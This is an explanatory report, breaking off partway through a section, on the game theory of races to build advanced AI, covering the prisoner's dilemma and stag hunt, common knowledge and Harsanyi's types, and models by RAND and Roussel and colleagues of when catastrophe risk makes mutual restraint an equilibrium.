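# Game theory of AI races: why it matters that catastrophic stakes are common knowledge

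## What does game theory assume that the players know?

In an AI race, states or companies compete to be the first to build powerful artificial intelligence. The winner may gain money, military strength or a say in how everyone else uses the technology. But rushing may raise the chance of a catastrophe, for instance if developers lose control of a system they had no time to test. A large enough catastrophe would harm the side that caused it as much as the others. Each side therefore weighs what it could gain against the danger to everyone, and its best choice may depend on what its rivals do.

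Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions of this kind, in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Pacuit and Roy call this strategic interaction in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. They distinguish a branch called epistemic game theory, which studies how the players' choices depend on what is assumed about their beliefs and rationality.

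Standard models assume that every player knows what each outcome is worth to every other player, knows that the others know this too, and so on without end. This strong assumption does little harm for many purposes, but it is much harder to defend in an AI race, where the sides may differ over how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be, and each may be unsure what the others think about it.

### Two games

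A game consists of a set of players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect unselfish interests, such as a government's concern for people abroad. The simplest models of an AI race have two players, side A and side B. Each can either race, which means developing at full speed, or restrain, which means slowing down or pausing for safety. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

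The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with this structure. The table uses Skyrms's payoffs for it, from *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), with the choices renamed. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better to race in both cases, so racing is A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best whatever the other side does. B's payoffs mirror A's, so racing is dominant for B as well. Both sides race and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had restrained.

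In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. The story about two prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. Flood and Dresher were testing the mathematician John Nash's concept of an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in the table. Mutual restraint is not one because either side could move from 2 to 3 by switching to racing.

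The stag hunt differs in one respect that matters. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone keeps to his post, while any of them can run off after a hare alone. Skyrms gives a hare a value of 3, a share of the deer a value of 4, and a failed deer hunt a value of 0. With restraint in the place of hunting deer, the game looks like this:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
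|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A side that races while its rival shows restraint now gets 3, which is less than the 4 it would get from joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gained by racing. Neither choice is dominant any more, because A does best by making the same choice as B. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists also call this a coordination game, an assurance game or a trust game.

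Trust matters because restraint is risky. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from restraining and 3 from racing, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. A side that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats both possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from restraint and will race. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but need a measure of trust to do so.

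The players need to know different things in these two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Racing would be A's best choice even if A knew nothing about what B wants. In the stag hunt, A has to predict what B will do, which depends on what B wants and what B expects A to do.

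What one player knows about the other can change the outcome. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt. A will race, since racing is its dominant strategy. B would restrain if A did, but if B knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, it can work out that A will race, so B races too. A gets 1 and B gets 3, whereas mutual restraint would have given them 2 and 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because B's reason to race depends on what it knows about A. If B had wrongly believed that A also had stag hunt payoffs, B might have restrained alone and got 0.

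### Complete information

A game has complete information when its rules, including everyone's payoffs, are common knowledge among the players. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), defines a game of incomplete information as one in which some or all of the players lack full information about the rules, whether about the others' payoffs or even their own, the choices open to each player, or how much the others know. He thought the game theory of his day had a serious defect because it dealt almost entirely with complete information, which participants in real economic, political and military situations often lack.

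Complete information is easy to confuse with perfect information, which means that each player, when its turn comes, knows what everyone has done so far. Two AI companies might each know the other's payoffs exactly but not know whether the other has begun to train a larger model. Their information would then be complete but imperfect. If instead each could see every step the other takes but didn't know how much the other fears a catastrophe, their information would be incomplete.

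### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

The phrase "common knowledge" has a narrower meaning in game theory than in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student already knows that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Peter's lateness is then mutual knowledge, which means only that everyone knows it. Then one student says aloud that Peter has told him he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but his lateness becomes common knowledge, because each student now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end.

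Applied to two sides in a race and the proposition that racing is dangerous, the chain runs as follows:

1. A knows that racing is dangerous, and B knows it.
2. A knows that B knows it, and B knows that A knows it.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows it, and B knows that A knows that B knows it.
4. And so on, with no last step.

Mutual knowledge requires only the first line of the list, and common knowledge requires all of it. Every line after the first concerns higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another side believes, or about what it believes that others believe.

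David Hume argued in 1740 that people who coordinate must know what to expect of one another, and Thomas Schelling made a similar point about guessing games in 1960. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how conventions, such as the meanings of words, persist without anyone having agreed to them. He argued that people follow a convention because it is common knowledge among them that everyone follows it and prefers to do so as long as the others do. The sociologist Morris Friedell had already formulated the idea mathematically in a 1967 technical report.

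Lewis argued that nobody has to think through every step of the endless list, which looks like too much for any person or government. The list is a chain of implications that follows from a few facts about a public event, which in the classroom is the student's remark. Every student heard the remark, and anyone who heard it could tell that everyone else had heard it too and could infer that Peter will be late. If the students also know that they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, each line of the list follows from the line before. Common knowledge can break down because some student may have missed the remark, or because another may suspect that she missed it or failed to understand it. If someone had told each student privately, the first line would hold, but the second might not.

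### Aumann's definition by events

Seven years after Lewis's book, the mathematician Robert Aumann restated the idea in a form that allows calculation. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses this definition to prove a theorem about when two people can hold different opinions, but the definition has since been used for other purposes. It replaces the chain of sentences with a list of possible states of the world and a record of which states each person can tell apart. An event here is a set of states, so "racing is dangerous" is the set of all states in which racing is dangerous.

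The following example adapts a puzzle about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common knowledge. Two sides each run safety tests in private. The tests never raise a false alarm, and if there is a danger, at least one side's tests detect it. That leaves four possible states.

| State | Racing is | A's tests | B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
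| 1 | dangerous | detect it | detect it |
| 2 | dangerous | detect it | miss it |
| 3 | dangerous | miss it | detect it |
| 4 | safe | find nothing | find nothing |

Suppose the true state is 1. A sees its own positive result, so A knows that the state is 1 or 2. Racing is dangerous in both, so A knows that racing is dangerous. By the same reasoning, B knows that the state is 1 or 3, and so B also knows that racing is dangerous. The danger is mutual knowledge. But A cannot rule out state 2, in which B would have found nothing and could not rule out state 4, where racing is safe. A therefore does not know that B knows racing is dangerous, so the second line of the chain is false and the danger is not common knowledge.

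Aumann's test for common knowledge avoids the nested sentences. It starts with the true state and adds every state that either side cannot tell apart from it. It then adds every state that either side cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on until there are none left to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the resulting set. Here the test starts with state 1 and adds states 2 and 3, each of which leads to state 4. Racing is safe in state 4, so the danger is not common knowledge.

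Suppose an inspector whom both sides trust announces, with both of them in the room, that racing is dangerous. Each side already knew this, but the announcement rules out state 4. Even in state 2, B would have learned of the danger from the inspector, and A knows this. Starting again from state 1, the procedure collects states 2 and 3 and then stops. Racing is dangerous in all three states, so the danger is now common knowledge. The test results are still not common knowledge, because A cannot tell whether B's tests detected anything.

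The procedure and the endless chain always give the same result, which Aumann proves in a single paragraph. A knows something if it holds in every state A considers possible. A knows that B knows it if it holds in every state that B might consider possible, given what A considers possible. Each further "knows that" extends the check to the states one step further out, and something is common knowledge if it holds in every state reached, however many steps are taken. The definition presupposes that each side knows which states the other can tell apart. In the example, A knows that B runs tests and what B would see in each state. Aumann saw no loss of generality in this, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it. That is a fair reply for a modeller, but the presupposition is demanding for a government trying to work out what a rival's laboratories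 can detect.

Even common knowledge of the payoffs does not determine what the two sides will do. Suppose that A and B have common knowledge that they are in the stag hunt and that both are rational. A can reasonably restrain if it expects B to restrain, and can just as reasonably race if it expects B to race. Either expectation is consistent with everything the two sides know about each other. Game theorists call a choice rationalizable if a player can justify it by an expectation of this kind, so both choices in the stag hunt are rationalizable. To pick out one equilibrium, the sides also need settled expectations about each other's choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports only limited progress in explaining where those expectations come from.

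### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Harsanyi's problem was that uncertainty about payoffs leads to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. If A does not know B's payoffs, A's choice depends on what it expects them to be, which Harsanyi called A's first-order expectation. The choice also depends on A's second-order expectation, which is what A thinks B expects A's payoffs to be, and on its third-order expectation, which is what A thinks B thinks A thinks about B's payoffs, and so on. Each expectation after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions one level down. Arms-control negotiators, whose situation helped to prompt the theory, face this regress when they wonder how badly the other government wants an agreement and how badly it thinks their own government wants one.

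Harsanyi dealt with this by imagining a lottery, held before the game begins, that assigns each player a type. A player's type is everything about it that the others may not know, including its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players. Each player sees only its own type, but they all know the probability of every combination of types.

Take two possible types for each side, one with the payoffs of the stag hunt and one with those of the prisoner's dilemma, and let the lottery have these made-up odds:

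| Probability of each pair of types | B: stag hunt | B: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag hunt** | 60% | 10% |
| **A: prisoner's dilemma** | 10% | 20% |

If A finds that it has stag-hunt payoffs, only the top row remains possible, and A concludes that B has them too with probability 60/70, or about 86 percent. If A finds that it has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, only the bottom row remains, and the probability that B has stag-hunt payoffs is 10/30, or about 33 percent. A's type therefore determines both its first-order and second-order beliefs. If A has stag-hunt payoffs, it thinks there is an 86 percent chance that B has them too, in which case B puts 86 percent on A having them. It thinks there is a 14 percent chance that B has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, in which case B puts only 33 percent on A having stag-hunt payoffs. The same arithmetic gives the third and all later levels,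 so the table's four numbers determine the entire infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

An equilibrium now consists of a plan for each type. Suppose both sides plan to restrain if they have stag-hunt payoffs and to race if they have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. If A has stag-hunt payoffs, it expects B to restrain with probability 86 percent. Restraint is worth about 3.4 to A and racing is worth 3, so A has no reason to depart from the plan. A side with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs also has no reason to depart, because racing is dominant for it. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, but it would stop being one if the 86 percent fell below the 75 percent that the stag hunt requires. It is also an equilibrium for every type to race.

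Besides not knowing its rival's tastes and fears, a side may not know how many advanced chips the rival owns, and therefore which projects the rival could carry out. Harsanyi showed that this uncertainty can also be represented as uncertainty about payoffs, because a project that a side cannot carry out is equivalent, for the analysis, to one with a payoff so bad that the side would never choose it.

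Even then, the players have some common knowledge, because they all know the odds of the lottery even if they don't know each other's types. Battigalli (2023) states explicitly in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that the analyst informally assumes the players commonly know the whole situation that the game with types represents, or at least that they commonly believe it and are right. For most of his analysis, Harsanyi also assumed that every player's beliefs come from the same lottery, so that players differ only because they have seen different things. He later extended the theory to players whose beliefs cannot all be derived from a single lottery. For AI, the assumption of a single lottery is open to doubt. Two experts can read the same papers, talk for hours and still put very different probabilities on disaster, and it is not obvious that private evidence explains the gap.

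### Knowledge and belief

Knowledge implies truth. If a bridge is safe, a person can believe that it is unsafe but cannot know it. The standard formal treatments take this as an axiom, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, removing it while keeping the other axioms yields a theory of belief. Lewis, who had chosen the term "common knowledge", called it "unfortunate" in 1978 because nothing in his account guaranteed that what people commonly "know" is true.

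Because only true things can be known, calling catastrophic stakes common knowledge implies that the stakes really are catastrophic. In a model, the modeller sets the cost of catastrophe and can assume that both sides know it. Outside the model, informed people dispute how large the risk is, so the accurate term is common belief, meaning that both sides believe racing is dangerous, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Whether this belief is true greatly affects what happens to the two sides after they choose, but it doesn't affect the choice itself. A mistaken common belief that racing is dangerous could lead both sides to hold back, and a mistaken common belief that it is safe could lead them to race into a disaster.

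Players in a game can be uncertain about any payoff, such as the profit from being first in an AI race, the military advantage, or the harm from falling behind. This report is about uncertainty over the harm from a catastrophe that would strike every side, whichever of them caused it. Each side has its own estimate of that harm, but it has to guess what its rival's estimate is and what the rival has guessed about its own. The report covers how restraint changes when those guesses are uncertain or wrong, including when both sides do fear the same catastrophe.

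## When does the risk of catastrophe turn a race into a coordination game?

Suppose first that both sides put the same figure on the harm a catastrophe would do, and that this is common knowledge between them. They may then be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how that figure compares with what a side can gain by racing. Two recent models work out the conditions for each game. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about which game describes the real race.

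### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace ("restrain") and a faster pace that gives less attention to risk ("race").

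Exactly one country builds AGI first and gets a prize A. The other gets a smaller prize B, because it can still adopt the technology afterwards. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that restrains comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer an expected loss c when AGI arrives. This covers loss of control over the system, its misuse to make new weapons, and war between great powers. Because c is an expected loss, a 10 percent chance of losing 400 counts as 40.

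The countries are alike, so one side's payoffs are enough to describe the game.

| Expected payoff to one side | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1−x)B − c |
| **It races** | (1−x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival shows restraint, racing raises a side's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1−x. Being first rather than second is worth A−B, so the side gains (0.5−x)(A−B) but incurs the loss c. If the rival races, racing raises the side's chance from x to 0.5. The gain is the same, but racing adds no further loss, because the rival's racing has already imposed c on both sides.

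The first-mover gain, g, is (0.5−x)(A−B). When g is larger than c, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When g is smaller than c, racing is better only against a rival that races, and the game is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt.

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, racing against a restrained rival raises a side's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, so g is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The payoffs for a small and a large catastrophe cost are then as follows.

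| Payoff to one side | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It races, rival restrains | 66 | 36 |
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |
| It restrains, rival races | 34 | 4 |

With c = 10, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the other side holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 50 each. With c = 40, a side that abandons mutual restraint falls from 60 to 36, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a side that stops racing on its own falls from 20 to 4.

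In this model, making the catastrophe worse never removes the second equilibrium, in which both sides race. At c = 400, a side facing a racing rival gets −340 if it races too and −356 if it holds back. The loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in the pre-emption race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The larger c is, the less a side has to trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose a side thinks its rival will restrain with probability p. Racing gains the side g whatever the rival does, but it adds a loss of c only if the rival restrains, because if the rival races, both sides lose c anyway. Restraint is better when p × c is larger than g, or equivalently when p is larger than g/c. With g = 16, a side must be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will restrain when c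 is 20, more than 40 percent when c is 40, and more than 10 percent when c is 160.

The game can also change while the danger stays the same. If the loser's prize rises from 20 to 80, perhaps because the winner has to share the technology, g drops to 4 and even c = 10 gives a coordination game. If instead racing works better, so that x is 0.1 rather than 0.3, g doubles to 32, and c = 20, which was enough for a coordination game before, now gives a dilemma.

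The coordination game depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things that later research could change. Suppose the expected loss to everybody is 40 with one racer and 60 with two. Then a side facing a racing rival gets 4 by restraining and 0 by racing, and restraint is dominant. This happens whenever the first and second racers each add more than g to the expected loss. That is quite possible in practice, since two hurried projects give two chances for something to go wrong.

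Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning interim returns from ordinary AI progress. The countries can then keep restraining themselves even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other races, and from then on always races. Suppose also that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and that interim returns are the same at either pace. With c = 10, a country that races first gets a one-round head start worth a tenth of 16, or 1.6. But it also commits both countries to an expected loss of 10, so racing first leaves it worse off. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has sped up.

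### A leader and a laggard

In the RAND model, no country starts ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to be ahead and ask whether a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be in a state's own interest. ASI is AI that far exceeds human thinking in virtually every economically relevant field. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

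Each state either races or pauses. A pausing state takes every precaution and makes slower progress, but it may still be the first to build ASI. Four quantities describe the situation:

- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, and is 0 when they are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its system, is worth 1−W. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
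- C is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, on the same scale. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be larger than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI can be built at all. But in their equations, one of the two states always builds it, and σ only weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

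A state's safety level, s, is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For state i facing state j, the expected utility is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1−sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1−W) − (1−sⱼ)C].

The winner's safety level determines the probability of catastrophe, so the first bracket contains the state's own level and the second contains its rival's. If both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses affects the odds as much as an extra lead of 1−s, or 0.15.

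Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82 percent of the time. If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.6949 − 0.1226C by racing. These are equal when C is about 1.6. If the rival races, it gets 0.1824 − 0.1226C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing, which are equal when C is about 8.9. There are three possible outcomes when the states are level:

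| Cost of uncontrolled ASI | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C below 1.6 | race | race | pre-emption |
| C from 1.6 to 8.9 | pause | race | trust |
| C above 8.9 | pause | pause | safe harmony |

Pre-emption corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma, and trust to the coordination game. Safe harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does, has no counterpart in the basic RAND model, because there everyone bears c as soon as one country races. Here, catastrophe can happen only if a racing state wins. A state that pauses against a racer still wins 18 percent of the time, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. That reduction is small, so C has to be nearly 9 before pausing is worth giving up an even chance of winning.

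A fourth outcome, subversion, is possible when one state is far enough ahead. Let Δ be 0.2, so that the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both follow the same policy, and let C be 2. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected utility from 0.12 to 0.21 by racing. The frontrunner still gets more by pausing (0.51) than by racing too (0.45). So the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, even though both consider catastrophe equally bad.

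### How much depends on the 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys, and put the median forecast of human extinction at around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. An earlier survey reported a combined 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The 15 percent lies among these numbers but isn't calculated from them. The surveys also didn't measure how much more dangerous it is to race than to pause, which is the quantity required for the model. Roussel and colleagues warn that such studies face significant uncertainty. The figure is best read as an illustration.

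The table below uses their formulas to show how far the thresholds move when an assumption changes. Each row changes one number from the example above and keeps the states level.

| Assumption changed | Trust begins at C = | Safe harmony begins at C = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty σ doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage W cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Risk from racing 5 percent | 2.9 | 5.2 |
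| Risk from racing 30 percent | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the last row, a greater risk makes unconditional restraint harder to achieve, because 1−s is both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains. Doubling the risk also doubles the head start, so a state that pauses against a racer hardly ever wins and can do little to prevent a catastrophe. In reality, some shortcuts may be very dangerous and save little time. The start of the trust range varies less, staying between 0.6 and 2.9 in every row. So in this model, level states are in a coordination game or better if they think a catastrophe would be about three times as bad as a safe win would be good, counting a safe loss as zero.

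### Which game describes the race?

Commentators who think that racing is dominant mostly argue without formal models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for a safety treaty. He argued that a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. In the terms of the RAND model, c and g grow together. He thought that any arms control agreement would be unstable, because each side would have an incentive to break out and would fear that the other might do so. The incentive is evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear is not, because it would be just as much a reason to race in a coordination game.

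James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute made a different case in October 2025, warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). He pointed to the more than $53 billion that Alibaba was investing in pursuit of superintelligence. He was still making this argument in May 2026, in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026). It is a strong argument against pausing alone, which is the worst result in both games (in the running example, its payoff is 34 when c is 10 and 4 when c is 40). To show that racing is dominant, he would also need to show that the United States should race even if it were sure that China had stopped.

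Hunter Ash, another critic of treaties, did address that case in 2026. He wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that those who fear AGI see building it and "firing" it as the same act. A country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, quotes both Aschenbrenner and Ash and responds with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone wins unless it loses control, which dooms everyone. If q is the chance of losing control, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when q × (the loss from doom) exceeds (1−q) × (the gain from winning). Ash's 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad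 as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 percent.

This comparison does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct within the model, but fear of losing still makes restraint harder. Suppose q is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 62 percent confident.

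*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system that could overcome a nuclear power's defences would give that power a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. It would also threaten the state that built it if the builders lost control, and its operators might be able to overthrow their own government. So whatever makes g large also makes c large. Aschenbrenner makes the same observation but puts it to the opposite use. Neither he nor Katzke and Futerman estimate which grows faster.

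Their conclusion that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, depends more on their assumption that states care above all about survival. If neither state builds superintelligence, both survive, so a state that only wants to be safe gains nothing by winning. Any real danger from racing then makes it prefer mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will too, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

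The bargain in both formal models is less attractive, because somebody wins the race even when both sides restrain themselves, so each side still has an even chance of losing. This matters a great deal to a state that thinks domination by a rival is as bad as human extinction, as Katzke and Futerman suppose. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such a state has W = 1 and C = 0, which puts it well inside the pre-emption range. The two papers can therefore imply opposite strategies for the same state, because Katzke and Futerman consider an agreement not to build superintelligence, while Roussel and colleagues consider an agreement to build it carefully. An agreement not to build it would do more to keep both sides safe, but only if it lasted.

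Even a state that wants only to survive may race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. In a stag hunt, racing can be rational even when both players' rationality is common knowledge, so Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic in suggesting that rational states could avoid such a race largely by recognizing each other as rational.

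In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing and change its payoffs in three steps. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

| Payoff to one side | Supporters' view | Add the risks of a race | Doubt the winner's advantage | Add the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
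| It races, rival restrains | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains, rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's analysis, the risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff for mutual racing but not for racing alone, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND model does subtract c from the payoff for racing alone, which is why a large enough c changes the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the game in the last two steps of their argument. First, they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since it might need a very large lead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. This lowers the payoff for racing alone to the level of mutual restraint. They then add the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which make mutual restraint better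 than racing alone.

They take no position on what a side should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a side makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They acknowledge that their table doesn't capture this, though it may well be true of governments, which watch each other for years.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, takes a position between the two camps. Roussel and colleagues group him with Katzke and Futerman, but he writes that without intervention the race "may become a prisoner's dilemma". He wants to change the game by having developers register their training runs in advance, share their models within a consortium, and lose access if an audit catches them cheating. He sketches a proof that cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the gains from shared knowledge are large enough, audits are affordable and the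 punishments are credible. But the proof relies on a theorem for games in which all players can see what the others do, and audits in his model catch only 80 percent of cheats, so the sketch leaves open whether developers in his consortium would keep cooperating.

All these authors treat a country as a single player. Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, objected that the payoffs to the people in the race can differ from the payoffs to everyone else. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, but it may matter very much to researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* commented that someone who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing may see building it quickly as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For that person, g could be larger than c even if c were larger than g for the country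 as a whole.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of g and c, which nobody has measured. Besides a valuable prize and a distrusted rival, a prisoner's dilemma requires that the people in charge think racing against a rival that has stopped is worth the danger it creates.

### One estimate for both sides

In both formal models, the two sides share a single estimate of that danger. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on their perception of the risk, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 as signs that the perceived cost is rising. But in their equations, C is an objective quantity, the same for both states. They expect that whether a moratorium is rational would depend on differences in the states' beliefs about C and on how much each state can find out about the other's beliefs, but they leave this to future work.

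Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries have the same information and so the same perceptions. They mention that this could fail if a country has private information, or if two countries draw different conclusions from the same information. Harsanyi's lottery of types represents uncertainty from private information, but differing conclusions are harder to fit into a single lottery.

Their report nevertheless recommends ways for the United States and China to share information and establish common knowledge, arguing that cooperation will not work without it. That may be good advice, but the model cannot support it, because its countries have common knowledge of the danger from the start. In the running example, a side that puts the loss from a catastrophe at 40 knows that its rival does too. Without that knowledge, it might be facing a rival that puts the loss at 10, for which racing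 is the dominant strategy.

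## Why might two sides that both fear catastrophe still race?

Suppose both sides in the running example put the catastrophe cost at 40, and this is common knowledge. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but neither side has an obvious reason to expect it. Roussel and colleagues say that states in this position fear their rival will exploit their pause. Yet a rival that puts the cost at 40 would be worse off racing alone, because it would get 36 instead of 60. The fear makes more sense if a side does not know what its rival thinks about the danger.

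Side A can lack the necessary knowledge in three ways, each of which can make it race. It may underrate the danger. It may see the danger but think that B underrates it. Or it may know that B sees the danger but think that B doubts whether A does. A is wrong about AI only in the first case.

The arithmetic below uses the RAND payoffs with made-up probabilities and estimates of the danger. Abraham and colleagues gave their countries a single shared estimate, so this example builds on their model but does not report their findings.

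### How much trust does an alarmed side need?

A side is alarmed if it puts c at 40 and unalarmed if it puts c at 10. The first-mover gain g is 16 for both, so racing is the dominant strategy for an unalarmed side.

An alarmed side should restrain only if it gives its rival's restraint a probability above g/c, which here is 16/40, or 0.4.

Now suppose both sides are alarmed, but each thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the other is. An unalarmed rival would certainly race, so each side sees at most a 0.3 chance that the other will restrain. Even at 0.3, an alarmed side expects 20.8 from restraint and 24.8 from racing, so both race. Each gets 20 by its own reckoning, but would have got 60 if both had restrained.

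If each side thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other is alarmed, restraint becomes possible. When alarmed sides plan to restrain, an alarmed side expects a payoff of 37.6 from restraint and 29.6 from racing, so the plan is an equilibrium. Everyone racing is also an equilibrium.

Doubt on one side can be enough to start a race. If A thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that B is alarmed, and B knows this, then B expects A to race and races too, no matter how sure B is that A is alarmed. If B doesn't know about A's doubt, B may restrain while A races and get 4, the worst payoff in the game.

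### Why is it not enough for each to know that the other is alarmed?

Suppose now that A and B have each learned that the other is alarmed, so the alarm is mutual knowledge. But A thinks B hasn't found out about A's alarm and still puts its probability at only 0.3, and B thinks the same about A.

A can work out that a B with such doubts would race, for the reason just given. A therefore expects B to race and races too, and B reasons the same way about A. Both sides race even though each fears the catastrophe and knows that the other fears it.

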